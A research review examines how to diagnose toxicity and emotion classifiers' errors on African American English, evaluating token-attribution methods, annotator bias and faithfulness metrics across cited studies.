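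The evidence for this difference is thin. Dhara and Sheth chose examples by hand from 4,000 test comments and did not measure faithfulness, meaning how well the scores reflect what the classifier relied on. They print SHAP scores for two comments that the classifier flagged and integrated gradients scores for a different comment that it didn't flag. They also take the similar numbers of false positives (118) and false negatives (120) as a sign that the classifier has no bias toward either label, but it flagged only 3% of the non-toxic comments and missed 38% of the toxic ones. Neither this study nor the news-bias study tests dialect.

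A larger comparison supports using token scores to find suspicious predictions. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested 16 versions of common explanation methods on comments that mention a race, gender or religion. They replaced the identity word with the name of another group and checked whether the original word's token score predicted how much the classifier's output changed. Leave-one-out did best for BERT classifiers, partly because it and the replacement test both alter the same word. Token scores were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several classifiers, so an analyst should use error rates for that. The study did not cover dialect words, which often have no obvious equivalent to swap in.

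### Searching for error-prone words

An analyst with thousands of words to consider may want software to suggest hypotheses. *iSEA* (Yuan, Vig and Rajani, 2022) presents a tool that groups texts by the tokens they contain, such as all tweets with the word "isis". The tool first narrows the vocabulary, usually to fewer than 500 candidates. It then looks for groups that cover at least 5% of the data and have a higher error rate than the data as a whole, and tests whether chance could explain the difference.

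For each group, iSEA also shows which tokens influenced the predictions. It takes the three tokens with the largest absolute SHAP scores in each text, then counts the texts in which each token raised or lowered the probability of a label. A score of 0.01 therefore adds as much to the count as a score of 0.60.

In Yuan and colleagues' example, few of a sentiment classifier's training tweets contained "isis", but the classifier treated the word as a strong sign of negative sentiment. Some of the test tweets were neutral news reports. The high error rate identified the group, the SHAP counts suggested a cause, and reading the tweets showed why the word was misleading.

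The default settings would work badly for a dialect that is rare in the data. In the invented test set at the start of this report, 50 of the 1,000 posts were in AAE, so a word used only in AAE posts would have to occur in all 50 to reach the 5% minimum. The comparison with the overall error rate is also misleading, because the classifier made mistakes on 26% of the AAE posts but only 6% of all posts. A harmless word scattered at random through the AAE posts would therefore seem to cause errors. Running the tool on the AAE posts alone would avoid both problems.

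Some suggestions will still be due to chance. If none of 500 words had a real link to errors, about 25 would pass a test at the usual 5% significance level. This is one reason to save fresh posts for step 6.

Yuan and colleagues interviewed three research engineers who tried the tool. Two found possible mistakes in the original labels. A search for error-prone words can reveal such mistakes as easily as it reveals faults in the classifier. One engineer had trouble interpreting rules about prepositions, a problem similar to the one with "on" in the Chicago tweets.

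Some cues are combinations of words, such as "smokin on". *Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns* (Hedderich, Klakow and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that searches for combinations that distinguish errors from correct predictions. The method favours a short list without repeated patterns, so one problem should not fill it with near-duplicates.

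### Changing the text

A pattern that holds up in the comparison is still a correlation. To test whether distractors caused the errors, Wu and colleagues replaced the wrongly chosen name or number in each of the 192 errors with a meaningless symbol. The program gave the correct answer in 48% of cases and a different wrong answer in 29%. In the other 23%, it still chose the same place in the text. Distractors therefore caused many of these errors, although the program usually answered correctly despite them.

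The result depends on how the analyst changes the text. Pezeshkpour and colleagues trained a sentiment classifier on film reviews and tested it on 100 reviews that contained a rating, such as "8/10". Deleting the rating flipped 9% of the predictions, but reversing it, for example from 8 to 2, flipped 34%. Deletion leaves the reviewer's other words, which usually point to the same label, while reversal makes the rating contradict those words and shows how often the classifier's prediction follows the rating.

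The obvious replacement for "dnt" is "don't", which keeps the meaning and removes the nonstandard spelling. Slang and swear words are harder to replace. Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, repeated the swear-word experiment by Harris and colleagues. They confirmed that replacing swear words in AAE tweets made harmful labels less common, but found that the results were very sensitive to the list of replacements. An analyst should try several replacements and report them all.

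The direction of each flip matters too, because removing a word may correct a false positive or make the classifier miss real abuse. A single flip rate combines the two. Inserting the word into other posts, as Zhong and colleagues did, also tests whether it can create new errors.

### Training-feature attribution

Token scores highlight words in the post that the classifier labelled. Pezeshkpour and colleagues wanted to find the words in the training data that led to the classifier's mistake. Their method, training-feature attribution, has two stages.

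The first stage, instance attribution, gives each training post a score for its influence on one prediction. One way to define influence is by how much the prediction would change if that post counted for more during training. The second stage looks for the tokens behind this influence. In one version,

score of a token in training post i = average of ∂I(t, i)/∂e over the numbers e in the token's embedding

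where I(t, i) is the influence of training post i on the prediction for test post t. A large score means that a small change to the token's embedding would noticeably change the training post's influence.

For example, suppose a classifier labels "yo! that's sick" as toxic, and one of the most influential training posts is "shut up!". The two posts seem to have little in common, but if the method highlights "!" in the training post, the analyst can suspect that the classifier learned to treat exclamation marks as a sign of toxicity.

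To summarise many training posts, the software takes the most and least influential ones, picks the top token from each, and counts how often each token appears. Pezeshkpour and colleagues tried this on the film reviews with ratings. Integrated gradients alone placed a number from 1 to 10 among the top five tokens for 78% of the reviews. Six versions of training-feature attribution ranged from 48% to 99%, and the one they used for tweets scored 98%.

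### "White", "you" and punctuation

Pezeshkpour and colleagues then turned to the 2017 Davidson data, using 5,000 of the tweets to train a BERT classifier and 2,000 to test it. Looking at influential training tweets without token scores revealed no clear pattern. They next collected the top tokens for misclassified tweets, leaving out words in a hate-speech lexicon:

- Feature attribution, which scores tokens in the misclassified tweets themselves, produced the full stop, "you", "@", "the", ":" and "&".
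- Training-feature attribution produced "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is".

To verify these results, they masked each token in tweets that contained it and measured the flip rate, the share of predictions that changed.

| Masked token | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| "white" | 33.3% |
| "you" | 13.6% |
| "the" | 12.7% |
| "is" | 12.5% |
| Full stop | 12.1% |
| ":" | 11.1% |
| "@" | 10.5% |
| "!" | 7.6% |
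| "&" | 7.1% |
| "trash" | 5.0% |
| A random token | 1.8% |

Every selected token had a higher flip rate than a random one. But Pezeshkpour and colleagues don't say how many tweets contained each token, so a flip rate of 33.3% could mean 1 tweet in 3 or 100 in 300. Tweets often contain several full stops or "@" signs, and masking all of them changes more of the text than masking one random token. The paper also doesn't report how many flips corrected an error.

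Pezeshkpour and colleagues set out to investigate bias against AAE, but they pooled all the misclassified tweets instead of splitting them by dialect, and none of the tokens they found is specific to AAE. The classifier's accuracy was 91.1%, which implies about 178 errors in 2,000 test tweets. Harmless AAE tweets that it flagged may have been a small share of these errors, because 83% of the dataset is labeled hateful or offensive, according to counts in Harris and colleagues' paper.

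Leaving out the lexicon words widens the gap. Pezeshkpour and colleagues excluded them because they regard such words as real signs of toxicity. In a harmless AAE post, however, a reclaimed slur or casual swear word may be the word the classifier wrongly treats as toxic. If the lexicon contained that word, it could not appear in the results. The experiment shows that the classifier was sensitive to "you" and punctuation, but not that these tokens caused its errors on AAE.

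It is also doubtful that "white" is a spurious cue in "white trash". Pezeshkpour and colleagues themselves define an artifact as a feature that correlates with a label in the training data but would not in a well-labelled sample of the posts the classifier is meant to handle. "White trash" is an insult, so the phrase would probably correlate with toxicity in both. Removing lexicon words one at a time could miss the phrase, because neither "white" nor "trash" is necessarily in the lexicon.

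The phrase "white trash" doesn't seem to fully explain the flip rates. Masking either word breaks the phrase, yet masking "white" flipped far more predictions than masking "trash". The classifier may react to "white" in other phrases too, or the tweets with "trash" may contain other insults that keep them labeled toxic. An analyst could separate tweets with "white trash" from tweets with phrases such as "white shoes" and mask "white" in each group. If many tweets in the second group flipped from toxic to harmless, that would be good evidence that "white" is a spurious cue.

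### Can people find the cues?

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also asked nine graduate students with relevant experience to find cues planted in film reviews. In one task, the researchers had inserted neutral adjectives such as "cinematic" into positive training reviews so that the classifier would link them with praise. Each student did three tasks with three kinds of explanation. For each task, the student saw ten misclassified reviews and could test the classifier on new text.

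| Explanation | Planted cues identified | Average number of tests | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 minutes |
| Integrated gradients | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 minutes |
| Training-feature attribution | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 minutes |

Students who saw only the influential reviews mostly gave up early. Highlighting tokens helped, especially in the training reviews, but nine students are too few for a precise comparison. Even with the best method, the students missed more than half of the cues. Their task was easier than investigating dialect errors, because they knew that a misleading word existed and the planted words almost completely determined the training labels.

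## Whose reading counts as correct

Researchers knew which words in the film reviews were misleading because they had planted them. With real posts, someone has to decide the right label before anyone can call a cue misleading. If annotators misread a dialect, a classifier can learn their mistake and be scored as correct for repeating it.

In African American English (AAE), "I saw his ass yesterday" means "I saw him yesterday" and is not an insult. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) reports that Perspective API gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%. If an annotator who doesn't know the construction labels the first sentence offensive, the high score counts as correct, and a highlight on "ass" looks sensible to anyone who reads the word the same way. Researchers call an explanation plausible when its token scores match a reader's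 idea of a good reason, so plausibility depends on the reader.

Wrong labels also hide mistakes from the analyst. If annotators wrongly label 40 of 100 harmless AAE posts offensive, a classifier that flags those 40 and 12 of the other 60 has a false positive rate of 20% (12 in 60) according to the labels, but the real rate is 52%. An analyst who computes token scores for the false positives will see only 12 of the 52 mistakes. The other 40 are counted as true positives, where "ass" seems to help the classifier.

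### Dialect and labels in two datasets

Sap and colleagues looked for this problem in the 2017 Davidson data and the Founta data. They used Blodgett and colleagues' model to estimate how likely each tweet was to be in AAE, then correlated the estimates with the crowdworkers' labels. The correlation was 0.420 for "offensive" in the Davidson data and 0.355 for "abusive" in the Founta data.

These correlations don't prove that the crowdworkers misread AAE. Davidson's team had searched for terms from a hate-speech lexicon, so its AAE tweets may contain more abuse than AAE tweets in general. But a single misread word can't explain the pattern either, because almost all the correlations held when Sap and colleagues left out the tweets containing each word in turn. The exception was "hateful" in the Founta data, where the correlation fell from 0.141 to 0.047 without the tweets containing the "-a"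 spelling of the n-word.

They then trained a neural network on each dataset and compared its predictions with the crowdworkers' labels:

| Training data and measure | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Davidson, false positive rate for "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Founta, accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |
| Founta, false positive rate for "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |

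The Davidson classifier was more accurate on AAE tweets, yet it flagged 46.3% of the AAE tweets that crowdworkers had not labelled offensive. Its accuracy and this false positive rate imply that at least 87% of the AAE test tweets were labelled offensive, so a classifier could score well by flagging almost everything in the dialect. If crowdworkers misread some of those tweets as offensive, the real false positive rate was probably higher.

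### Telling annotators the likely dialect

To test whether annotators' knowledge affects their labels, Sap and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets from the two datasets. One group of crowdworkers saw only the tweet. A second also saw its likely dialect, and a third saw the author's likely race, which the researchers inferred from the dialect. Each tweet got five annotations per group. These are the shares of "yes" answers for AAE tweets:

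| What the annotators saw | Could offend anyone | Offends the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Tweet and likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Tweet and author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information made annotators significantly less likely to think a tweet could offend somebody, but only the information about race made them significantly less likely to be offended themselves.

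The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the dialect, because the added instructions also told workers that the n-word and the suffix "-ass" are considered harmless in AAE. Workers may simply have applied this rule, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some may also have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Lower numbers also don't necessarily mean better labels. The sample deliberately included tweets from every toxicity category, and the researchers had no labels from AAE speakers to show which changed answers were improvements.

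Information about an author can also make labels worse. Garg and colleagues write that it can help annotators understand a seemingly offensive word but can also trigger their prejudices.

### Annotators' race and beliefs

Race is an unreliable guide to how someone will label AAE, so hiring Black annotators may not solve the problem. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts, including five in AAE. Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts. However, these five posts contained no vulgar words, which seem to be the words outsiders are most likely to misread. The researchers also grouped annotators by race, not by whether they spoke AAE.

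Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were slightly more likely to call the AAE posts racist, but the correlation was only 0.089, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. They also tended to find anti-Black posts less offensive, and that correlation was much stronger, at −0.513.

A second study used 571 posts, 270 of them in AAE, and allowed swear words and slurs. Conservative annotators rated the AAE posts as more offensive and more racist than liberal annotators did. The gap in racism ratings was larger for posts with the n-word (regression coefficient 0.465) than for AAE posts overall (0.206).

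Two groups of raters can give similar ratings overall but differ more on individual posts. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) compared African American raters with a control group on 25,500 news comments. The two groups were about equally likely overall to call a comment toxic, but their average ratings differed by at least one point on a four-point scale for 12.4% of the comments, with disagreements in both directions. Chance explains some of this, since each average came from only five ratings. The researchers selected many of the comments for their mentions of African American or LGBTQ people, and did not study dialect.

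### Emotion labels from Los Angeles

Dorn and colleagues, who used AAE speakers' labels to judge emotion classifiers, started with 2.7 million tweets posted in Los Angeles County between 2010 and 2014. Software scored each tweet from 0 to 1 on a list of AAE features. The average of these scores is the tweet's dialect density:

dialect density = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_K) / K

where f₁ is the score for the first feature and K is the number of features. Tweets at 0.07 or above counted as high-density. Density had a correlation of 0.68 with the share of African American residents in the author's neighbourhood, which suggests that it does pick up AAE.

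Two of the features are the n-word and "ass" constructions, as in "I divorced his ass", so a classifier that reacted only to swear words could make more mistakes on high-density tweets without responding to AAE grammar. Davidson and colleagues saw the same kind of circularity in their own method.

About half of the 875 labelled tweets were high-density, and the three AAE speakers alone set the standard for those. Two people labelled 76% of them, and one person labelled the other 24%. All the annotators, including outsiders, set the standard for low-density tweets, with an average of 3.4 people per tweet.

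Measured against these labels, SpanEmo's false positive rate for anger is 25% on low-density tweets and 60% on high-density ones. SpanEmo's very low threshold can't explain the whole difference, because GPT-4o-mini labeled tweets directly, without that threshold, and its false positive rate for anger was still 2.8 times as high on high-density tweets as on low-density ones.

Using different annotators for the two sets of tweets is a weakness, because the labeling standard changes along with the dialect. But this probably doesn't explain the gap in anger. The AAE speakers marked more anger than outsiders did, so using only their labels should leave fewer angry-sounding tweets in the "not angry" group and make false positives rarer.

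Dorn and colleagues also ran several models on all 2.7 million tweets. Predicted anger tended to be higher in neighbourhoods with more African American residents, with a median correlation of 0.27. A researcher who used these models to map public mood could mistake a dialect for hostility. But the full set isn't labelled, so nobody can tell how much of this correlation comes from errors.

### Comparing the cues behind the labels

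Dorn and colleagues then asked which dialect features went with the labels of AAE speakers, outsiders and models. They fitted a separate linear regression for each emotion and each annotator, treating a model as one more annotator:

label = b₀ + b₁f₁ + b₂f₂ + … + error

Each coefficient b estimates how much the label changes with one feature when the other features stay the same. The average absolute value of a feature's statistically significant coefficients summarises its influence.

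| Feature | AAE speakers | Outsiders | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ass" constructions | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| N-word | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

Dorn and colleagues conclude that profanity influences outsiders and models more than it influences AAE speakers. The table fits that conclusion, especially for outsiders and the n-word, but it is weak evidence about what the models relied on, because a regression coefficient is not a token score. If tweets with "ass" also tend to contain words such as "hate", a model could react to those words and "ass" would still get a large coefficient. Masking "ass" in the same tweets and rerunning the model would test this directly.

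The regressions also fit poorly. Even for anger, where they fit best, the features explained an average of 20% of the variation in AAE speakers' labels and 26% in outsiders' labels. For the models' anger labels, the figure was 27% for SpanEmo and 15% to 18% for the other three, whose labels therefore followed the listed features less closely than the AAE speakers' labels did.

Averaging only significant coefficients can also create a difference where none exists. Suppose the n-word has coefficients of 0.30 and 0.10 on two emotions, for both a speaker and a model. The speaker labelled fewer tweets, so only the 0.30 is significant and the speaker's average is 0.30. Both of the model's coefficients are significant, so its average is 0.20. Taking absolute values also hides whether a feature raised or lowered a label.

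The figures for AAE speakers come from three people, too few to separate a community's reading from individual habits. The paper reports 11 annotators in its introduction and 12 in its methods section, and four of those 12 are co-authors. For these reasons, the 0.03 gap between speakers and models on the n-word supports only weak conclusions.

### The case for in-group labels

In-group annotators belong to the speech community whose text is being labelled. The simplest argument for using them is that they know the language. Dorn and colleagues give the example of "You're a fool", which white readers may take as an insult but which often signals playful banter among African Americans. An outsider who misses this has misunderstood the meaning, and adding more outsiders won't correct the error if they misunderstand it too.

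Language models are not a neutral substitute. All 19 models that Törnberg tested rated AAE texts as less professional in tone and their writers as less educated, although nothing in the dialect's grammar justifies either judgement.

In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should use in-group labels as the "gold standard" for scoring a classifier. They collected labels for 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Black people, Muslims and women. Members of the group a post was about disagreed with outsiders on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders more often saw harm where members did not, although for posts about Asian people they more often missed harm that members saw.

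Suvarna and colleagues also trained the same language model on three sets of labels and tested each version on 669 posts. Accuracy was 75.2% with in-group labels, 74.9% with a majority vote of both groups and 72.3% with outsiders' labels. The first two differ by only about two posts. In-group labels also served as the answer key, which favours a model trained on that kind of label. The experiment shows that a model trained on outsiders' labels predicts in-group judgements less accurately, but it can't show that those judgements are right. The posts were machine-generated statements about groups, so the results provide little evidence about understanding AAE.

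### When a community disagrees

Members of a community may not agree on a single correct label. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked members of three communities about posts containing slurs that some members have reclaimed. Six Black annotators labelled 100 posts with the n-word. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, was only 0.19 on whether the word was derogatory and 0.17 on whether a moderation system should report the post if its author was Black. Interviews suggested that personal history shaped people's answers. The researchers conclude that community membership is not enough to establish a gold standard.

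This is a serious objection for slurs, but the low alphas may overstate the disagreement. When the annotators assumed that the author was not Black, alpha for reporting fell to −0.06. Alpha can be near zero even when people mostly agree, if they give nearly every post the same answer. For example, if annotators each independently choose "report" for 95% of posts, any two will agree about 90% of the time, yet alpha will be about zero.

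Some disagreement also came from missing context. Two annotators gave opposite labels to a post about people wanting "a lemonade moment" because one recognised a possible reference to Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense. They might have agreed if they had seen the conversation around it.

Speakers who disagree about slurs may still agree about the rest of their dialect. For example, AAE speakers may differ over whether a post with the n-word should stay online but agree that "finna" is harmless. In the Los Angeles study, AAE speakers agreed with one another on anger more than outsiders did (Cohen's kappa of 0.71 versus 0.50). The 0.71 figure comes from only three people, but it suggests that speakers can agree well on some questions.

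One reply to the objection is to keep the spread of annotators' labels instead of reducing them to one. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues recommend this for toxicity, where they consider a majority vote inadequate. If five of ten AAE speakers call a post toxic, its label becomes 0.5. A classifier score of 0.9 is then too high, but the analyst has no basis for calling every highlighted word a mistake. If none of the ten call the post toxic, the same score is a clear error, and its token scores are better evidence that the classifier relied on a wrong cue.

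Chance and colleagues evaluated Perspective by comparing its score for each post with the share of annotators who would report the post, then averaging the absolute differences. For posts with the n-word, the average difference was 0.42 when annotators assumed a Black author and 0.14 when they assumed a non-Black author. Perspective's scores were much closer to Black annotators' judgments of the word when they assumed an outsider had written it.

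The share of annotators who choose a label means little unless enough people annotate the text. The two datasets in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) average about four and six annotators per text, even after the researchers removed texts with too few annotations. With four annotators, one person's answer changes the share by 25 percentage points.

Combining everyone's answers can also hide how speakers of the dialect read a post. Suppose nine outsiders and three AAE speakers label a post, and six of the 12 call it toxic. If all six are outsiders, they may have misread the dialect. If two of the six are AAE speakers, AAE speakers may disagree among themselves. The combined share is 50% in both cases, so an analyst can tell the cases apart only if the dataset records which annotators speak the dialect.

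## Whether the scores can be trusted on unfamiliar text

Even when speakers of a dialect agree that a classifier mislabelled a post, the analyst needs to know whether the token scores are faithful, because the scores can highlight words that seem to explain the error but that the classifier did not rely on.

### A sensible highlight that is false

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* describes a way to catch false highlights. The researchers invented tokens that don't occur in real text and inserted them into copies of Wikipedia comments. They relabelled each copy to match its token, so that one token always meant "toxic" and another "not toxic". BERT classifiers trained on the original comments plus these copies were right at least 99.7% of the time on test comments where only the planted token determined the label. Classifiers trained without the copies were right 50% of the time, no better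 than guessing.

Suppose a classifier labels "what an idiot" as toxic because the comment also contains a planted token. An explanation that highlights "idiot" would be wrong, even though most readers would find it convincing, because the classifier would also label "what an angel" as toxic if it contained the same token.

The researchers checked how often each method gave its top scores to the planted tokens. They also tried a cue made of two tokens that signalled a label only when both were present. For the toxicity classifiers built on BERT, the planted tokens filled these shares of the top places:

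| Method | One-token cue | Two-token cue |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 99% | 99% |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 100% | 59% |
| LIME, 100 altered copies | 67% | 54% |
| Integrated gradients, explaining logits | 69% | 50% |
| Integrated gradients, explaining probabilities | 28% | 29% |

With the settings in the last row, integrated gradients gave the top score to the wrong token in 72% of the comments with a one-token cue. The simple gradient method found the single planted token only 37% of the time on an LSTM, although it looks like the safe choice. An analyst therefore has to test a method on the classifier being diagnosed. Real dialect cues are also harder to find than a planted token, because a planted token has no other use and decides the label alone.

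### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Nobody knows in advance which words the classifier relied on in a real post, so researchers test an explanation by removing words and checking how the output changes. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022) uses two standard measures. Let p be the probability of the label that the classifier chose for the full text, and let R be the highest-scoring tokens.

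comprehensiveness = max(0, p(full text) − p(full text without R))

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(full text) − p(R alone))

Comprehensiveness is high if the classifier loses confidence without the highlighted words. Sufficiency is high if those words alone keep its confidence up. To compare texts, Chrysostomou and Aletras rescale both measures by D, the drop in p between the full text and an empty input:

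normalised comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / D

normalised sufficiency = (sufficiency − (1 − D)) / D

In the "sick ass beat" example, the toxicity score was 0.80 for the full phrase and 0.10 for "beat" alone. If "beat" is treated as the empty input, D is 0.70. Suppose an explanation highlights only "sick". Removing "sick" lowers the score to 0.60, so normalised comprehensiveness is 0.20/0.70, or 0.29. Keeping "sick" and removing "ass" gives a score of 0.70, so sufficiency is 0.90 and normalised sufficiency is 0.60/0.70, or 0.86.

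The highlight on "sick" is correct, but its comprehensiveness and leave-one-out scores are low because "ass" keeps the toxicity score high when "sick" is removed. A low value therefore doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong. Chrysostomou and Aletras calculate comprehensiveness and sufficiency for the top 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the results. The 2% setting is of little use for a ten-token tweet, because 2% of ten tokens is less than one token.

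### Why random scores are a necessary comparison

Chrysostomou and Aletras tested whether explanations become less faithful when a classifier is given unfamiliar text. They trained BERT on six datasets: two of film reviews, one of Yelp reviews, and three of Amazon reviews (digital music, pantry goods and musical instruments). They tested each classifier on reviews from its own dataset and from two others. They scored the tokens with five explanation methods and used random scores as a baseline.

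They expected faithfulness to fall on the unfamiliar reviews, but in many cases it seemed to rise. These are some of the normalised comprehensiveness scores:

| Trained on | Tested on | Random | Attention | Integrated gradients | Attention scaled by gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Yelp | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Yelp | Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Digital music | Digital music | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
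| Digital music | Pantry | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| Musical instruments | Musical instruments | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Musical instruments | Pantry | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.51 |

When the digital music classifier moved to pantry reviews, integrated gradients rose from 0.17 to 0.25, but random scores also rose by 0.08, so the method's lead over random stayed at 0.04. When the musical instruments classifier moved to pantry reviews, attention scored 0.22, compared with 0.27 for random scores, which means the words it picked were less influential than words picked at random.

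Random scores could rise because removing almost any words shifts the classifier's confidence on unfamiliar text. They could also rise because D is smaller there, which inflates normalised comprehensiveness for every method. In both cases, the increase is not evidence about the explanation method. Chrysostomou and Aletras therefore recommend relying on a method for unfamiliar text only if it beats random scores, and they treat a larger gap as a sign of greater faithfulness. Attention scaled by gradients passed this test in every comparison.

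Comparisons between dialects have the same problem. If comprehensiveness were 0.25 on posts in African American English (AAE) and 0.17 on posts in Standard American English, the difference alone would not show that the explanations are more trustworthy for AAE. That would require comparing each score with a random baseline computed for the same dialect.

None of these experiments involved a change of dialect. Pantry reviews differ from instrument reviews mainly in subject, while an AAE post may also contain unfamiliar grammar, unfamiliar spellings and familiar words used in other senses. The change of subject was also fairly mild in some cases. For example, the instruments classifier's F1 score fell only from 71.5 to 68.2 on pantry reviews.

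Chrysostomou and Aletras also tested two-stage classifiers, in which the first stage selects some words and the second receives only those words. On unfamiliar reviews, these performed about as well as ordinary classifiers. Because the second stage can't use words the first left out, this design removes some of the doubt about faithfulness, but the analyst still doesn't know why the first stage selected "dnt".

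### Deleted words and unfamiliar text

Both measures, like LIME and leave-one-out, rely on the classifier's output for texts with missing words, which it may never have seen in training. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) gives the example of a developer who trains BERT to rate the sentiment of single words from a dictionary, and an analyst who explains a rating by replacing the word with the mask token. The token score is the difference between the word's rating and the output for the mask, but the mask never occurred in the dictionary, so nothing in the sentiment training determined that output.

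The planted-token experiments suggest that this matters in practice. On average, LIME found the planted tokens less reliably when it deleted words than when it replaced them. As a replacement, the unknown-word token usually worked better than the mask token, perhaps because the classifiers had seen the unknown-word token, but not the mask token, while learning the task.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) proposes making masked text familiar to the classifier by masking random tokens in half of the examples in each training batch. After this training, masking the highest-scoring tokens should hurt performance more than masking random ones if the scores are faithful. This method requires retraining the classifier, so it doesn't help with a commercial service. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) raises the same objection to sufficiency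 and comprehensiveness, because they remove tokens entirely. Softer versions of the two measures hide only part of each token's embedding, with the amount depending on the token's score.

A text with a word deleted can still be grammatical in a dialect. Deleting "is" from "she is tall" leaves "she tall", which the annotation guide in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* gives as an example of ordinary African American English (AAE) grammar. But "she tall" is unfamiliar to a classifier trained on little AAE, whether a speaker wrote it or an analyst produced it by deletion. Repairing the altered texts would not help if the original post is already unlike the training data.

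### Filling the gaps with a language model

*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma et al., 2026) replaces words instead of deleting them. The method selects which words stay unchanged, and a language model replaces the rest with fluent text. Each post gets 20 versions, half intended to preserve the classifier's label and half intended to change it. The method then runs the classifier on all the versions and fits a linear formula, as LIME does.

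They compared the resulting scores with the words that people had marked as reasons for the label. Their main measure, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a marked word scores higher than an unmarked one, so random scores would give about 0.5.

| Method | Film-review sentiment | Hateful and offensive posts | Ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
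| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

These results measure plausibility, meaning agreement with human highlights, though Mihaila and colleagues describe them as evidence of "fidelity" and faithfulness. A method could score well by highlighting "idiot" in every insult, regardless of which words the classifier had used. The design might encourage this, because the language model is given the target label and its own associations with hateful posts affect the replacements. Changing only the language model, and not the classifier, moved the figure for hateful and offensive posts between 0.550 and 0.659.

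Broken text alone is also unlikely to explain LIME's low figures. Noise should pull a method's score towards 0.5, but LIME's 0.255 means that it usually ranked the marked words below the others. Something systematic, such as how negative scores were treated, may have contributed.

The test set contained 150 texts, all of which the classifiers had labelled correctly, and it left out harmless posts from the hate-speech data. It therefore included no false positives, which are the errors an analyst of AAE most needs to explain.

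Mihaila and colleagues warn that the language model could introduce demographic biases, particularly across dialects, but they did not test for this. Its fluent replacements could easily turn a dialectal post into standard English. Suppose the method masks "finna" in "he finna leave" and the language model writes "he will leave". The toxicity score may then fall because "finna" is gone or because the whole sentence is now standard English, and the linear formula would attribute the drop to "finna" either way. The language model could also misinterpret the words it keeps. In AAE, "kitchen" can mean the hair at the nape of the neck, and a model that interpreted it as a room might fill the gaps with words like "cupboards".

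Mihaila and colleagues also ran an older method that asks a language model to paraphrase the whole text. It failed to produce an explanation for 86% of the hateful and offensive posts, probably because safety filters blocked the paraphrases. Filters might also block rewrites of friendly posts that contain reclaimed slurs. Before relying on generated replacements, an analyst could ask AAE speakers to read a sample and count the dialect features that have disappeared.

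### Cues that nobody suspected

Finding a planted token is easier for someone who knows it is there. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when people don't know what to look for, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In the training data, one class carried a spurious cue: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a classifier as "spurious" if adding the cue to images it had assigned to other classes moved more than 85% of them into the class linked to the cue. For "normal" classifiers the figure was below 10%.

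The researchers then compared heatmaps, which score each part of an image much as token scores rate words. Heatmaps from the spurious classifiers were fairly similar to an ideal map of the tag. On a scale where 1 means identical, integrated gradients reached 0.79 for dog photographs, but it also reached 0.77 for normal classifiers, which ignored the tag. A highlight on the tag was therefore almost no evidence that the classifier used it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, which, like a grammatical feature such as a missing verb, has no single spot to highlight.

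Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Answers ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and only some participants knew about possible spurious cues. These are the median answers for the spurious classifiers:

| Explanation | Participants not told about cues | Participants told about cues |
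|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for concepts named in advance | 3 | 2 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method worked for participants who did not know about the cues. This slightly understates the effect of heatmaps, which lowered the median from 4 to 3, though a 3 still indicates hesitation rather than rejection. They advise starting from a suspected cue and computing scores for inputs that contain it. For dialect, somebody must first think of "dnt" or a missing "is" as a possible cue, and AAE speakers are more likely to do so than outsiders.

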